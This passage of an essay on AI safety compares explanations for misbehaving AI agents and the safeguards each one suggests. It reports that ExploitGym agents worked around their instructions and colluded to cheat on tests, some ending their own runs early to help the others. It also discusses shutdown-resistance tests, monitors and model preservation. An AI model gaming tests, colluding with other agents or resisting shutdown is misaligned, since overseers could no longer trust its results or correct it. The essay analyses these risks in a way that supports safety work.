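He still saw reasons for safeguards. An AI that wanted to benefit people would have its own reasons to guard against faults in itself. Radiation might flip a bit in its memory, for example, and turn it into something it would now regard as dangerous. Its programmers could honestly ask it to help build protections against such faults. He contrasted a professional paranoid, who takes every real possibility of failure seriously, with an adversarial paranoid, who thinks of the AI as an enemy.

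This approach is attractive because, in the shutdown tests, Gemini complied when its instructions made clear which aim came first, without anyone having to build a stronger barrier. But Gemini already gave great weight to following instructions. The ExploitGym agents understood their instructions and worked around them, so explaining the purpose of the rules again might have achieved little. Yudkowsky allowed for an AI with an unforeseen and quite inhuman tendency that pushed it towards the limits of a wish, and a trained refusal to give up on impossible tasks is a fairly good example.

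Yudkowsky's objection that safeguards against betrayal come too late is strongest for a superintelligent AI that nobody can stop, and weaker for present systems, which developers can isolate, switch off and study. Up to a point, separate computers, limited access and a person who can end the run protect people equally well whether or not the AI intends harm, so developers can use them without knowing its motive.

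Other safeguards depend on which explanation is right. If an agent is resentful, its operators should treat it better and give it a way to complain, and they should not expect a stricter rule to help. If it is pursuing a task, they can give it tasks with a clear end and count stopping on request as success. Boudry rejects the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's law that a robot must protect its own existence, and says that an AI should be indifferent to being shut down by authorised people. If the agent is following a learned script, developers can change its training texts and exercises, and users can avoid instructions that read like the opening of a thriller. If its instructions conflict, operators can state which takes priority and test many wordings, since the next user will phrase things differently.

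Someone who expects AI to hate humans may focus all their safety work on the wrong problem. A monitor that searched agents' messages for threats against humans would have found little on the ExploitGym message board, where the agents mostly discussed passing a test. OpenAI would have done more good by finding the tasks that no honest agent could pass. When a system rewards passing tasks that can't be passed honestly, only cheating can earn the reward on those tasks, and a capable agent can discover this without disliking anyone.

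An AI that bears no malice may still be unsafe. Rajamanoharan and Nanda describe the shutdown results as evidence of accident risk, meaning that ambiguous instructions can lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended. They treat this as a legitimate concern because no user can foresee every situation an agent will meet. Boudry thinks chatbots that plead for their lives are only playing a role, but he still advises against giving today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts. Both warnings are sensible, and a headline such as "AI has no survival instinct, researchers find" would leave them out.

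Measures that work under several explanations are more valuable when nobody knows which explanation is right. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and the company could use them to run the model again. Anthropic also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record any preferences they express about future models, though it did not commit to acting on those preferences.

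If a model resented being discarded, the interview would be a small improvement in how it was treated. A model that wanted to preserve itself or its goals would lose less by accepting retirement, because it might run again. If models follow scripts, the promises give later models true accounts of uneventful retirements to learn from. They also mean that a model that reads about its replacement need not mistakenly assume that the company is about to erase it.

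Preserving models is cheap, but each of these benefits is limited. A stored model makes no progress on its task, so an AI that counts sand would still prefer to keep counting. The models also have to believe the promise, which is harder when they can't go to court to enforce it. In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's test, the prospect of permanent deletion made no difference once the instructions were clear, so a promise of preservation could not have improved the result. The promise would also have had little effect on the ExploitGym agents, some of which ended their own runs early to help the others cheat.
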